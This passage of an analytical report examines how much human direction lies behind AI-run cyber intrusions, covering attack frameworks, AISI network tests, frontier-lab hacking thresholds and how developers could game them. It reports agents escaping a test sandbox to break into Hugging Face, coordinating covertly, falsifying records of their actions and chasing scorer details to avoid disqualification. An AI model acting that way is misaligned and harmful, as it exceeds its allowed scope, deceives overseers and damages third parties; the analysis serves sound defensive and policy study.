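The techniques don't have to come from the framework either. CyberStrikeAI did about as well with fewer tools, so its methods may come mostly from people whose writing was in the model's training data, and only a little from the framework's author.

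CISA's statement about vulnerabilities may already have an exception. Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, cites an Amazon report that Chinese hackers allegedly used Cairn to discover a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker, while breaking into universities in Asia. If they did, Cairn's author can't have built in an attack for that flaw. But one possible case doesn't overturn CISA's general observation, which is based on what the agency calls "numerous" incidents. A spokesperson wouldn't tell Greig how many federal agencies the attackers had hit.

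### Who decided what in four other cases

Maniath and Jasmin (2026), in *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems*, describe an attack on an internet provider by attackers using CyberStrikeAI. According to Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026), the attackers were searching subscriber records seven minutes after the first recorded command, and after thirteen minutes they had planted files for remote control on three more servers. These timings leave out any preparation before the first recorded command.

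When direct connections to the outside failed, the operation sent its traffic through another server inside the network. This workaround depended on how that particular network was arranged, so choosing it counts as directing the attack. Decipher attributes the choice to the software acting autonomously. However, it happened "within minutes", which is long enough for a person to read a message and type a suggestion. ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP’s Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026) notes that Microsoft itself does not go as far as calling the operation fully autonomous.

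A smaller correction shows how an author's and an agent's choices can combine. After failing once to contact a database service, the agent slightly changed two numerical settings and tried again. CyberStrikeAI has a feature that reads a tool's output and revises the settings without asking the operator. CyberStrikeAI's author decided beforehand that a failure should lead to another attempt, but left the agent to work out the new settings during the run.

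Microsoft saw the same habits in seven more intrusions, whose victims included a government body, a national rail operator and two universities. These similarities across unrelated victims could arise because a framework's author shapes the attacks that strangers carry out with it, or because all eight intrusions involved the same attackers or the same model.

In another campaign, perhaps neither the tool's author nor its operators chose the individual victims. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX to search GitHub for secrets, which applications use like passwords. Agents then used these secrets to act inside the organisations that owned the applications. The attackers chose what to search for, but the search results must largely have determined who the victims were. GTG-1002's operators, by contrast,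 chose their targets themselves.

The agent that Symantec described in October 2026 divides the work between model and tools more clearly, at least in theory. Poireault reports that its instructions included about 74 tools and allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval. Symantec calls the model "a reasoning engine that plans and drives the attack", while ready-made modules do the scanning and break-ins. Incalmo divides the work in much the same way.

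However, Symantec's evidence is about the agent's design. Its researchers captured the instructions with a decoy that posed as an unprotected AI service but didn't run the attacker's tools. The 100,000 actions are therefore a limit written into the agent, and the researchers didn't see how many it could complete or how well it planned.

People were much more active in an attack that Symantec describes in *How AI Revived a Stalled Attack on a U.S. Retailer*. In September 2026, the attackers first typed commands by hand and made mistakes, and security software stopped every malicious program they tried to run. The next day they submitted long, error-free scripts for almost two hours, some with comments that read like a model's reasoning. Within minutes they were collecting passwords and moving to other machines.

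A model apparently worked out the steps that revived the attack on the retailer, but a count of human messages would make that attack look far more human-directed than the cryptocurrency campaign, because people kept submitting scripts. Counting the scripts wouldn't show whether the attackers were choosing carefully among the model's suggestions or just pasting in whatever it produced.

### Can an author direct an attack on an unknown victim?

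ARTEX's author arguably helps direct the attacks. An operator with minimal expertise can't choose a method, so it has to come from elsewhere. The author decided which specialised agents ARTEX has and how it breaks a goal into tasks, and this affects every intrusion that uses the software. These decisions may have influenced more attacks than any single operator has.

Autumn-27 replies that the attacks go against the software's purpose. That matters a great deal for blame but much less for autonomy. If a criminal had written the same code to rob banks, the agents would have made the same choices in the same networks. Fischer made a similar point about the intentions of Ernie's parents.

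The people who still distribute ARTEX know about the attacks, so they may deserve more blame than the author, who withdrew it. But someone who only passes on a copy does not direct an attack, because they make no choices about how it goes.

A better reply is that the author knew nothing about the targets. Autumn-27 couldn't choose which of a bank's servers to attack first. The author couldn't stop the attacks either, as the spread of ARTEX after October shows. That alone doesn't settle the question, because a person can direct an attack by planning it in advance. But such a planner at least chooses a route through the victim's network, which the author could not do.

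The author could still direct a run to some extent by fixing the order of the model's tasks. But ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI both appear to give the models general roles and leave them to work out much of the sequence. Gibson describes ARTEX's agents as planning their own tests and investigating what they find, and Decipher describes CyberStrikeAI's workflows as non-linear, with methods that change in response to results.

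For these reasons, ARTEX is better described as "equipment" than as "direction", at least as its author released it. Equipment can still be decisive, as Incalmo was for the models of 2024 and 2025. An ablation that runs the same models against the same targets with only a bare command line would show how much ARTEX adds.

An operator who rewrites a framework's code for one victim's network becomes a framework author too, and the decisions built in for that network would direct the attack on it. The Hacker News reports that the security company ReversingLabs examined 184 copies that operators had built from 11 different versions of ARTEX. An investigator therefore can't tell from the name ARTEX alone which human choices a run contains.

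### Dividing 500 hours among the victims

Some people might prefer to count the author's working time as part of the human share of each attack. Suppose an author spends 500 hours building a framework, and in every attack that uses it, the operator spends 10 minutes and the AI works for three hours. The two columns differ only in the number of targets.

| | 30 targets | 3,000 targets |
|---|---|---|
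| Building time per target | About 17 hours | 10 minutes |
| Operator's time per target | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| AI's time per target | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| Human share, without building time | 5% | 5% |
| Human share, with building time | 85% | 10% |

The example does show how sharing software reduces the labour each attack takes. A group that has to build its own framework needs a lot of skilled labour per victim, unless it attacks many of them. Once strangers can copy the framework, the labour per victim falls to minutes, and new operators don't have to build anything. Three thousand targets is a reasonable assumption for a framework like ARTEX, since a single campaign had 292 objectives.

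But the example doesn't show that the AI is more autonomous when there are 3,000 targets. Suppose the first victim is a small hospital. The attack on it is the same in both columns, with the same code, the same message from the operator and the same choices by the model. Yet the human share of that attack falls from 85% to 10% because other people later attack other organisations. What happens elsewhere months later can't change whether the model was autonomous inside the hospital's network.

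The author's decisions also keep their full effect as the software spreads. If the framework always tries stolen passwords before anything else, it does so in the three-thousandth attack just as it did in the first. Dividing the author's hours by the number of victims gives less time per attack, but it doesn't reduce the effect of that decision on each one.

There is also no obvious place to stop counting hours. The framework runs other people's scanners, on an operating system that thousands of programmers wrote, with a model that took a company months to train. Including all of those hours would make the human share of almost any attack enormous, but leaving them out while keeping the author's 500 requires a reason other than time. One possible reason is that the author was deciding how to attack. In that case, an assessment should examine those decisions, whose number and importance don't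 depend on how long they took.

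## Intrusions without a human-built attack layer

In some AI-run intrusions, the model works from a command line with standard tools, and nobody has prepared an attack procedure for it. These intrusions have no framework author whose decisions could count as human direction. If such a run succeeds, any hidden human direction would have to come from the scanners, the prompt or the training data.

### Newer models with standard tools

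In 2025, models achieved very little on multi-host networks without Incalmo. Claude Sonnet 4.5's two command-line successes on the copy of the Equifax network were an early sign of change, because Anthropic reports that the model did not get the choice of flaw from a prompt or database.

It isn't clear how complete those two thefts were. Anthropic says in an announcement, quoted in Schneier on Security's *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities*, that the model can steal all the simulated personal information, but the run it describes in detail ends with "2+" of the 48 database files.

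AISI has since tested stronger models on The Last Ones, its simulated company network. According to The Decoder, the network has around 20 machines in four sections, and the model starts without passwords. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* says the testers explicitly directed the model to attack and gave it access to the network.

| Model | Network | Complete attacks |
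|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |

The April version completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, so its seven unfinished attempts must have averaged about 18. It never completed Cooling Tower, which represents an industrial site, but it got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so its ability to attack the industrial equipment wasn't tested. AISI reported the newer version's results in May.

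These results aren't directly comparable to Incalmo's 37 networks out of 40. The Last Ones is smaller than the networks in that study, and a complete takeover is a much harder goal than stealing a single file. Neither test had active defenders, and AISI's models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. Still, a model can now finish a long attack across a network without an attack layer, which no model managed in the 2025 experiments.

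AISI's attacks begin "at the point of initial network access", which helps the models substantially because they skip the difficult stage of getting into the network. They still have to work out where to go next. The other human contributions were the goal and the kind of tools that human testers use every day.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had asked them to. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The company didn't know whose system it was and guessed that the attacker had built it on software for security research. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. They had been taking an internal test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can turn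 software flaws into working attacks.

OpenAI had given the agents a goal other than attacking Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the instructions allowed each agent to use only one specified flaw in one target program. The researchers, from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, examined about 1,300 transcripts at OpenAI's offices.

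The tools were ordinary too. OpenAI's technical report describes an isolated working environment that included a command line, Python and a way to install software packages, but had no direct internet access. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure the most they could do. It used short, general prompts, and the report describes nothing that resembles an attack framework.

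The agents chose nearly everything else. They reached the internet through previously unknown flaws, inferred that Hugging Face might hold material related to the test, and found passwords its users had left exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own commands on 41 of the company's production servers and copied four private code repositories. They went from one server to administrator-level control of several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

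On either reading of the Pentagon's definition, this was an autonomous attack. OpenAI selected neither the company nor the machines inside it.

The agents' reason for attacking is further evidence that no person was directing them. Hugging Face and OpenAI both concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scoring worked. The agents had already found a way to get the right answers, but believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have submitted those answers and passed. Anyone at OpenAI directing the attack could have told them it was unnecessary.

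OpenAI could have stopped the runs at any time, which on Mayoral-Vilches's strict view would make it part of every decision. But it didn't connect its agents with the intrusion until 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, so its ability to stop the runs couldn't influence how the attack went.

### Agents that took orders from other agents

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many were following orders. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Other agents later took over coordinating the attack.

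Under Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definition, direction from another AI system reduces an agent's autonomy. By that definition, a single agent that carried out an assignment from another agent wasn't fully autonomous, even though no human had directed it. The group as a whole was fully autonomous because its orders came from its own agents.

The agents invented a kind of approval point, where an agent could announce a plan and wait in case another agent vetoed it. In one case, an agent waited about 40 seconds, received no reply and went ahead. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure how much all this coordination helped. They also relied heavily on AI agents of doubtful reliability to read the transcripts, so the precise percentages may be wrong, though the broad pattern of assignments is probably sound.

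### What OpenAI contributed without meaning to

OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents. During training, some agents had also earned rewards for probing their surroundings and using tools in unintended ways. This behaviour became more common, though OpenAI hadn't set out to teach it. The training made an attack of this sort more likely, but it didn't determine the choice of Hugging Face or the way into it.

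Human-written software could have greatly restrained the agents. In a test after the incident, OpenAI found that using the prompt and agent software from its commercial products could reduce its agents' tendency to attack systems outside their task more than a hundredfold. Leaving that software out was a human decision with serious consequences, but it wasn't a decision about how to attack.

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* says the novelty is the attacker's speed and autonomy, "not the moves it makes". This is fair as a description of general techniques, since stealing passwords and moving between machines are old methods. But the agents also used previously unknown flaws and had to combine them with passwords they found along the way, so the familiar techniques don't show that people had already worked out this attack.

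Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) asks why nobody is prosecuting OpenAI and how the case differs from the Morris worm, a self-copying program that escaped the control of its author, Robert Morris, in 1988. The two cases may well be legally similar, but they differ in autonomy. The worm could use only the ways of breaking into computers that Morris had written into its code, while OpenAI's agents found theirs during the attack.

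### A DeepSeek agent that chose its own targets

Few real attackers leave as much to the model as OpenAI unintentionally did. An operator in Zhuhai, China, came close. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, disclosed the operator's work on 30 July 2026. The operator ran a DeepSeek model in Hermes Agent, an open-source agent program that isn't specifically for hacking, and sent it instructions through Telegram.

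This setup contained some human knowledge of how to attack. The operator had added written procedures for breaking into a certain kind of web page and for searching an index of machines connected to the internet. The setup also included a tool server, written by someone else, that could search the same index and prepare scans. But none of these specified the order of the attack's steps or the victim.

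Unit 42 recovered one session, from 7 May. The model began with Langflow, a program for building AI applications. It downloaded a published attack and found 84 installations to try it on. Only one ran a vulnerable version, and its settings blocked the attack. The model decided that Langflow wasn't worth more effort, compared ten product families and switched to n8n, which people use to automate office work. It sampled about 100 of the 25,209 n8n installations in China, probed roughly 40 and found three running vulnerable versions. It couldn't get into any of them, and a scan of more than 50 others found no way in either.

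The DeepSeek agent chose both the flaws to exploit and the victims, whereas human operators picked the targets in the GTG-1002 campaign. By that standard, the agent was more autonomous than Claude was in that campaign, but it was also much less successful. The operator caused the confirmed damage through separate manual work, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems.

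Unit 42 thinks the automated attacks came close to succeeding, because less cautious settings on the targets would have let the model in. That may be true, but choosing targets whose settings allow an attack is part of an attacker's job. Unit 42 also says the system did "hundreds of hours" of human targeting work in minutes, which seems high for a search that probed about 40 addresses.

The case also shows how missing evidence can lead to a claim of autonomy. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* says that the operator sent one instruction "and walked away". Unit 42 says only that it couldn't recover any operator input after the initial task. The operator may have sent more messages that haven't survived, or may have watched the whole time. There was at least one other Telegram command, though perhaps in a different session. It led the agent to start a file server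 in the wrong folder, which let the researchers see everything.

### Attack tools that models wrote

The DeepSeek agent used attacks that people had published, but a model can also write its own. The clearest examples from 2026 come from the Hugging Face intrusion. On 11 July, one of OpenAI's agents wrote a small remote-control program that let agents keep sending commands to captured servers. The program spread to more servers that evening. A separate run read some of the results the program had collected, without having to break into the servers itself.

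The agents also exchanged thousands of files, of which Wijk and colleagues could decode 4,489, including several hundred of plain program code. Agents built and maintained shared tools for reaching the internet and monitoring programs that warned other agents when their environments were about to lose recent work. One tool, which falsified the record of an agent's actions, spread to about 7% of the agents in the transcripts.

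Some of this software remained after the runs that produced it had ended. On 19 July, agents based on a different OpenAI model found code and secret keys that earlier agents had left behind. The later agents used the code and keys to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems.

Most of these programs were small, and many had a single purpose. None was a model-written equivalent of Incalmo, with a general set of commands that would work on dozens of networks. The agents' system of assignments and vetoes performed some of the functions of orchestration code, but agents could ignore it, and several did.

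Attackers may also be using model-written tools by hand. Unit 42 found signs that the operator in Zhuhai had used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, in the folders containing the attack programs. These folders matched the successful manual campaigns. The chat logs are missing, so we can't tell whether Codex wrote anything that the operator then used.

### Does it matter that a model wrote the tool?

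Suppose a model writes an action layer like Incalmo in one run, and a week later another model uses it to rob a company. The log of the robbery would look the same if a person had written the layer. Is the second run still partly under somebody's direction?

One possible answer is that the direction in such a tool now belongs to the model, but "the model" can mean several things. The agents of 19 July ran on a different model from the one that did most of the earlier work. Even if both runs use the same model, the later run has no memory of writing the layer and has to learn what the layer does from the code or the instructions, as somebody who downloads ARTEX would.

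Two runs are sometimes connected closely enough to treat as one. Early in the Hugging Face incident, an agent running out of budget met a new agent with the same task and far more budget left. The first agent sent its notes to the new one, which continued the work and became the main coordinator. If we count the two runs as a single attempt, the choices in the notes were made within that attempt. A run that finds a tool an unknown agent left on a server months earlier has no such connection to that agent.

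Where there is no connection, it seems best to judge a model that writes tools as we would judge a human who writes a framework. The remote-control program carried whatever commands the agents sent, so it was equipment. The code and keys that the agents found on 19 July gave access to one particular system. By making a choice that fitted that target, the earlier agents partly directed the later run.

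Under the training-data objection, even these intrusions are human-directed, because models learned their methods from people. That reasoning would make every AI-run intrusion human-directed, with or without a tool. But the 2026 cases vary a great deal in how much the model relied on people's earlier work. Sonnet 4.5's attack on the Equifax copy is near the high end. Anthropic describes the attack in one place as built "from scratch" and in another as "reproduction of a preexisting exploit" for a flaw from 2017. If the second description is right, a person had worked out the essential part years before.

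OpenAI's agents exploited flaws that no one had described, so they can't have memorised those attacks. They also learned some habits from rewards in training rather than from human examples. And they learned from one another. When the message system became crowded, one agent set up a personal inbox. Others followed, and about eight hours later an agent saw one of the newer inboxes and decided to copy the idea. The model learned what an inbox is from human writing, but it would be odd to credit the writers with that agent's decision.

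Or perhaps authorship is irrelevant and only choices made during the run count. The first claim is persuasive. If a model had written the same code as a tool's human author, the tool and any run that used it would behave the same way. The manual attacks from Zhuhai also support this claim. Even if Codex wrote the operator's attack programs, the operator chose the victims and ran the attacks, and nobody would say that Codex was directing them.

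Choices made before run time also count. An operator who writes four hundred commands in advance for one company's network has directed the attack, and so has a model that does the same. If we looked only at run time, when a simple program carries out the commands, we would conclude that neither had directed the attack.

So a tool directs a run just as much whether a person or a model wrote it, although who wrote it determines whether that direction comes from a person. It also affects how much the attacker depends on other people. An attacker who needs a human-built layer has to wait until somebody writes one, and may be stuck if it doesn't suit the target. A model that can write a good layer removes that obstacle for itself and for other models. Small models did better with Incalmo than large models did without it, so a large model might need to write such a layer only once for many small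 ones to use.

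## Rules for counting human-built tools in a test of autonomy

The tools that testers give a model can determine whether it counts as dangerous. Suppose a company had promised to stop training its models once one of them could break into half of the 40 simulated networks in the Incalmo study. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on three networks with a command line and on 37 with the layer. The company would have had to stop training if it had tested with the layer, but not if it had tested only with a command line.

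Real thresholds are vaguer than this, but several companies have published levels of hacking ability at which they will add safeguards or halt development.

### What current thresholds cover

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the clearest link between hacking and halting development. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. A "tool-augmented model" reaches the threshold if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks for them "without human intervention". A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies from start to finish, "given only a high level desired goal".

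Tools plainly count when the model is looking for flaws. "Intervention" most naturally means something people do during a run, as in the Pentagon's directive, so an attack layer that an expert built beforehand wouldn't keep a model below the threshold. The wording about strategies is less clear. A model that follows a plan fixed in orchestration code hasn't devised a strategy, and a model that receives an expert's playbook has been given more than a goal. A model using Incalmo may or may not meet the threshold, since it plans the attack but doesn't work out how to carry out each step.

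On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. The announcement restates the threshold but leaves out "tool-augmented". OpenAI may only have been shortening the text, but a reader could conclude that the model has to find the flaws unaided. Both wordings may change, because OpenAI said eleven days later that it was rewriting the whole framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

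OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with a Californian law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its highest tier for hacking repeats the Critical threshold, including the term "tool-augmented". OpenAI says scaffolding keeps improving, so it treats a single test of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use.

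The EU code has no fixed threshold for hacking. It lists cyberattacks among the risks that companies must assess, but companies define their own tiers. Under the code, they should also draw out at least as much capability from a model in testing as realistic attackers could, including by giving it scaffolding and tools. This supports counting human-built software, although the code doesn't specify which software an attacker would realistically have.

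The hacking threshold in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) does not depend on how much a human is involved. A model reaches it by helping enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. A model that advises a person at every step could do that, and so could one that works alone. Google's evaluators try to supply "appropriate scaffolding" so that they test the kinds of system people will probably build around the model, but they have to judge for themselves what is appropriate.

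The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, automated research, and sabotage by AI systems, but none for hacking. Anthropic covers hacking in a separate compliance framework, which sorts models into tiers.

Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares the thresholds of six companies that belong to the Forum, an industry body. It finds that they broadly agree on two dangers: a model that greatly helps people with little expertise, and an AI system that carries out whole attacks "without human intervention". An AI system normally includes the software around the model, so the second description seems to allow tools. The Forum also warns that developers equip and prompt their models differently, which makes their test results hard to compare.

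### Five possible rules

A more precise threshold would need a rule about tools. Five rules are plausible. They all forbid human direction during the run, but they differ in what the model may have when it starts.

Under a run-time rule, only human choices made during the run count against autonomy. This is close to the ordinary meaning of "without human intervention", and it reflects defenders' concern with whether an attack has to wait for people, as GTG-1002's did at each approval point. The rule fails worst when an operator has written every command in advance, because the run counts as autonomous even though a person chose every step.

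Under a command-line rule, the model gets an ordinary command line with standard security tools and no attack framework. Its success can't then be attributed to a procedure that an expert built into a framework, and different laboratories can copy the set-up fairly easily. But the rule can make a dangerous model look harmless, because attackers will use the best software they have. It would do this with the small models that did so well with Incalmo.

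A public-tools rule allows anything that anyone can download and excludes software that a company or group built for itself. It best matches what an ordinary criminal can get, which includes ARTEX but not a spy agency's private framework. Its worst failure is that a test without private frameworks like GTG-1002's provides little evidence about the attackers with the most skill and money, such as spy agencies.

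A general-methods rule lets the model use any tool, public or private, that would work unchanged on many other networks, but nothing prepared for the target. This separates equipment from direction better than the other rules do. But the rule doesn't require the model to do anything difficult, so even a successful run by Caldera, which has no language model, would count as autonomous. There is also no natural line between a method that suits thousands of networks and one that suits five.

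The remaining option is a two-result rule, under which testers run the model with and without the attack layer and report both results. The other rules give a single verdict, whereas a report of "37 with the layer and 3 without" shows how dangerous the combination is and how much the model depends on the layer. Repeating the comparison with each new model would also show how quickly that dependence falls. But if a halt depends on the test, someone has to decide beforehand which result counts, and a company that wants to carry on will prefer the lower one.

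### How the rules judge four cases

The table applies the rules to Sonnet 4's attack with Incalmo on the Equifax copy, the GTG-1002 campaign, the cryptocurrency campaign with ARTEX, and the intrusion at Hugging Face.

| Rule | Incalmo run | GTG-1002 | ARTEX campaign | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run-time | Autonomous | Not autonomous | Autonomous, as far as the database shows | Autonomous |
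| Command-line | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Autonomous |
| Public-tools | Autonomous only if the layer is public | Not autonomous | Autonomous while the code was public | Autonomous |
| General-methods | Autonomous | Not autonomous | Autonomous, unless the objectives specified a route | Autonomous |
| Two-result | 37 of 40 networks with the layer, 3 without | No result without the framework | No result without ARTEX | One result, because there was no layer |

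The four rules that give verdicts agree on GTG-1002 and Hugging Face. They disagree on the Incalmo run and the ARTEX campaign, where the operator was absent and the software did much of the work. Those conditions are now the easiest for attackers with downloaded frameworks to create, so the choice of rule affects a growing number of real attacks.

GTG-1002 fails every rule because of its human approvals. If the group had made each approval automatic, the campaign would count as autonomous under the run-time and general-methods rules. It would still fail the command-line rule and, because its framework was private, the public-tools rule. Claude's technical work might have been the same either way, so a verdict of "not autonomous" mainly reflects how the group chose to supervise the campaign and is very little evidence of what Claude could have done unsupervised.

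The command-line verdicts also call for caution because they describe only how these runs happened. A model that used a framework may not have needed it. Of the three runs that used one, only the Incalmo run has a published comparison without it.

The Hugging Face agents used custom software that they wrote themselves during the attack. A rule limiting agents to the command line or public tools should allow this, since its aim is to exclude help from people. The rule would need different wording for software left over from earlier runs, which the agents of 19 July found and used.

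An "autonomous" verdict also isn't a finding of danger. The ARTEX campaign meets three of the rules and stole nothing.

### Danger and the model's own ability

The best rule depends on the threshold's purpose. If the threshold is meant to measure danger, evaluators have to predict what attackers could do with a model. Attackers use whatever works, so evaluators have good reason to include any tool that attackers could get. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether a theft succeeded because of Sonnet 4 or Incalmo. Google's threshold is of this kind, so it can leave out any mention of human intervention.

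Other thresholds are about what the model itself can do. Researchers measuring how fast models improve have to remove the attack software or keep it the same, or they may mistake better software for a better model. A company that wants to know whether its model could break out of a test environment, as OpenAI's agents did, has a similar reason to control for the software.

The best test of independent ability would withhold the tools that people might give the model, but not those it could find or write itself. A model with internet access could download a public framework without help. Choosing that framework, setting it up and using it well would be the model's own achievements.

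OpenAI's reasons for the Critical threshold include attacks on military or industrial systems and attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure. A company can prevent much misuse by outsiders by not releasing the model. While training continues, the main dangers are that somebody steals the model or that the model attacks something on its own, and a halt in training has to address both. A thief would certainly use good tools, but a model acting on its own might have only a command line.

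When a test is used to decide on a halt, it makes sense to try several set-ups, including a bare command line, and base the decision on the best result. That result will usually come from a set-up with human-built software, but such software can also make a model perform worse, as Lin and colleagues found with Incalmo on the university network. If the company publishes the other results too, readers can see how much of the ability comes from the model itself.

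The strongest objection to this policy is that a developer who has changed nothing could have to stop work because somebody else released a good framework. Stopping also wouldn't take away the models that attackers already have. Still, the developer's next model would probably be more dangerous with the same framework, and the framework will still exist if the test excludes it.

Existing results suggest how far the choice of rule could shift a halt. Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, far exceeded the invented limit of half the networks when it used the layer. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, captured at least one flag on six of eight networks without a layer. The two sets of networks weren't the same, and other models may have passed either test sooner. But if the nine months between those releases are roughly typical, the shift would be months rather than decades. In 2026,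 a framework like ARTEX can spread around the world within months.

### How developers could exploit each rule

If a rule counts only what people do during a run, a developer who wants to stay below an autonomy threshold could add a person who clicks "yes" every hour and learns nothing about the attack, then report that the run had human approval. A seller who wants to advertise autonomy could have people write the route through the network into the code the day before, so that nobody has to intervene during the run. Testers can prevent the first trick by repeating any approved run with automatic approvals.

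A developer could easily weaken the command-line rule while still following it. Prompts, time limits and computing budgets all affect the result, so a developer could give a model a poor prompt and half an hour, then truthfully report that it failed at the command line. The developer could also train the model to work through the company's own action layer, then test it without that layer.

A public-tools rule gives companies a reason to keep good software private. A company could leave a powerful in-house framework out of the test as "custom", even though its staff use it every day and a thief might steal it along with the model. The meaning of "public" is also open to dispute. Someone who read the word literally could have dropped ARTEX from the test the day after its author withdrew the code, even though copies were still spreading.

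A general-methods rule is vague enough to be abused in two ways. An evaluator who knows which flaws the test network contains can fill a library with attacks on exactly those flaws, and each attack will still be general. Incalmo's library came close to this, though its designers weren't trying to pass a threshold. A developer who wants a low score can call any useful attack specific, because it works only on machines that have the flaw it exploits. Choosing the test network after the tools are final would stop the first abuse but not the second.

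The two-result rule lets developers choose the layer. A company could pick one poorly suited to the test, as Incalmo was to the university network, and announce that human-built software makes no difference. An outside body could limit this risk by choosing the layers or by asking for the best result from several.

### When somebody publishes a framework

Under a public-tools rule, a model could fail the test on Monday and pass it on Wednesday because somebody published a new framework on Tuesday. The model's abilities would be the same, but more people could use it to attack. The change in result is reasonable if the rule is meant to measure danger, but absurd if it is meant to measure the model's own ability.

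Publishing an attack tool can also leave a new model further from a threshold, even though it makes the world more dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum's comparison includes Amazon's threshold, which requires a model to help attackers "beyond other publicly available research or tools". Once anybody can download a strong framework and connect it to an open model, a new model adds less to what is already available. SecurityBrief UK reports a similar example from Anthropic: finding the software flaw Log4Shell before it became public would have greatly helped attackers, but finding it now would add nothing.

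A fixed baseline avoids this drift. When OpenAI decides which dangers to track, it compares them with what people could do without frontier AI, using tools such as those available in 2021. Google compares its models with a world without generative AI. New frameworks built around language models don't change either baseline, though both become harder to picture over time.

Companies also need to know when to test again. Google fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it, and assesses a later version if it has changed enough to undermine the earlier judgment. It may also update its risk assessments in response to incidents after release. But a new attack framework changes what people can do with a model without changing the model itself, so it wouldn't trigger a full assessment on the ground that the model had changed. A threshold based on danger should therefore list new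 software as a reason to repeat the test. It should also include a margin, because better frameworks will soon follow the best one available on the day of the test.

### What each observer can see

Testers can log every command and approval in a laboratory, but the evidence from a real attack is split between the victim, the company that supplies the model and, with luck, an investigator who obtains the attacker's server.

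| Observer | Built-in decisions | Approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | Sees their effects, and may notice the same habits at other victims | Sees pauses at most |
| Model provider | Sees instructions and advice sent to the model, but not what a tool does internally | Sees an answer only if it reaches the model, and may not know who or what gave it |
| Investigator with the server | Can read the framework's code and settings | Can read stored approvals, but not those given elsewhere or deleted |

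The victim is in the worst position to tell whether a model or a programmer chose each step, because the commands and network traffic in its logs look the same either way. Hugging Face, for example, guessed wrongly about the software behind the intrusion it suffered. Comparing attacks on different victims helps only a little, because shared patterns can come from a model as well as from a framework.

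A provider sees much more of the model's reasoning but much less of the software. It receives everything the model reads, including the operator's goal, any playbook and the tasks that orchestration code assigns, but it can't see what happens inside a tool. If a model orders Incalmo to move to another machine, the provider sees the order and the result, but Incalmo selects the attack on the operator's computer. A provider is therefore most likely to miss decisions built into the tools.

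Approvals are hard to count because the same message telling the model to continue could come from a person who has studied the findings for an hour or from a program. Response time can help tell them apart, since a program usually answers at once, but a program can also be written to delay its reply.

Attackers can also divide a run between providers. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), who study how to detect AI attackers, expect that no single observer will have enough data if attacks continue to spread across models and platforms. They mention a break-in at Mexican government bodies and water utilities in which the attackers used both OpenAI's models and Claude. Neither company would have complete records of such a run. If the attackers run an open model on their own machines, no provider will have records of its use.

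Of the three, only an investigator who has the server can read the built-in decisions directly. The investigator can compare the code with published versions of the framework to find the operator's changes, then check whether any of those changes fit only the victim's network. That is enough to apply a public-tools or general-methods rule. The run-time rule is the easiest to state but harder to apply, because the investigator has to show that no human intervened during the intrusion. Unit 42 had the Zhuhai operator's files and still couldn't rule out further messages. An operator may also have approved a step by telephone.

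Investigators can collect a large amount of evidence and still not know whether an AI took part in an intrusion. The Hacker News' *Hackers Compromise 24 Check Point Management Servers in Suspected AI-Driven Attack Campaign* (2026) describes a campaign against 22 organisations in October and November. The security company GreyNoise recorded more than 1,400 network sessions, 800 traces of commands and 1,200 files. It suspects that the attackers used AI agents but has not confirmed it. If investigators can't be sure that a model took part, they have little chance of working out which choices the model made and which its framework made.

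### Decoys for AI attackers

Defenders can collect better evidence by setting up honeypots, which are decoy systems that exist only to be attacked, and recording everything intruders do there. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend building honeypots designed to attract AI agents, because researchers know almost nothing about how such agents behave in real attacks. They also expect the agents to vary their methods, which would soon make any identifying pattern out of date.

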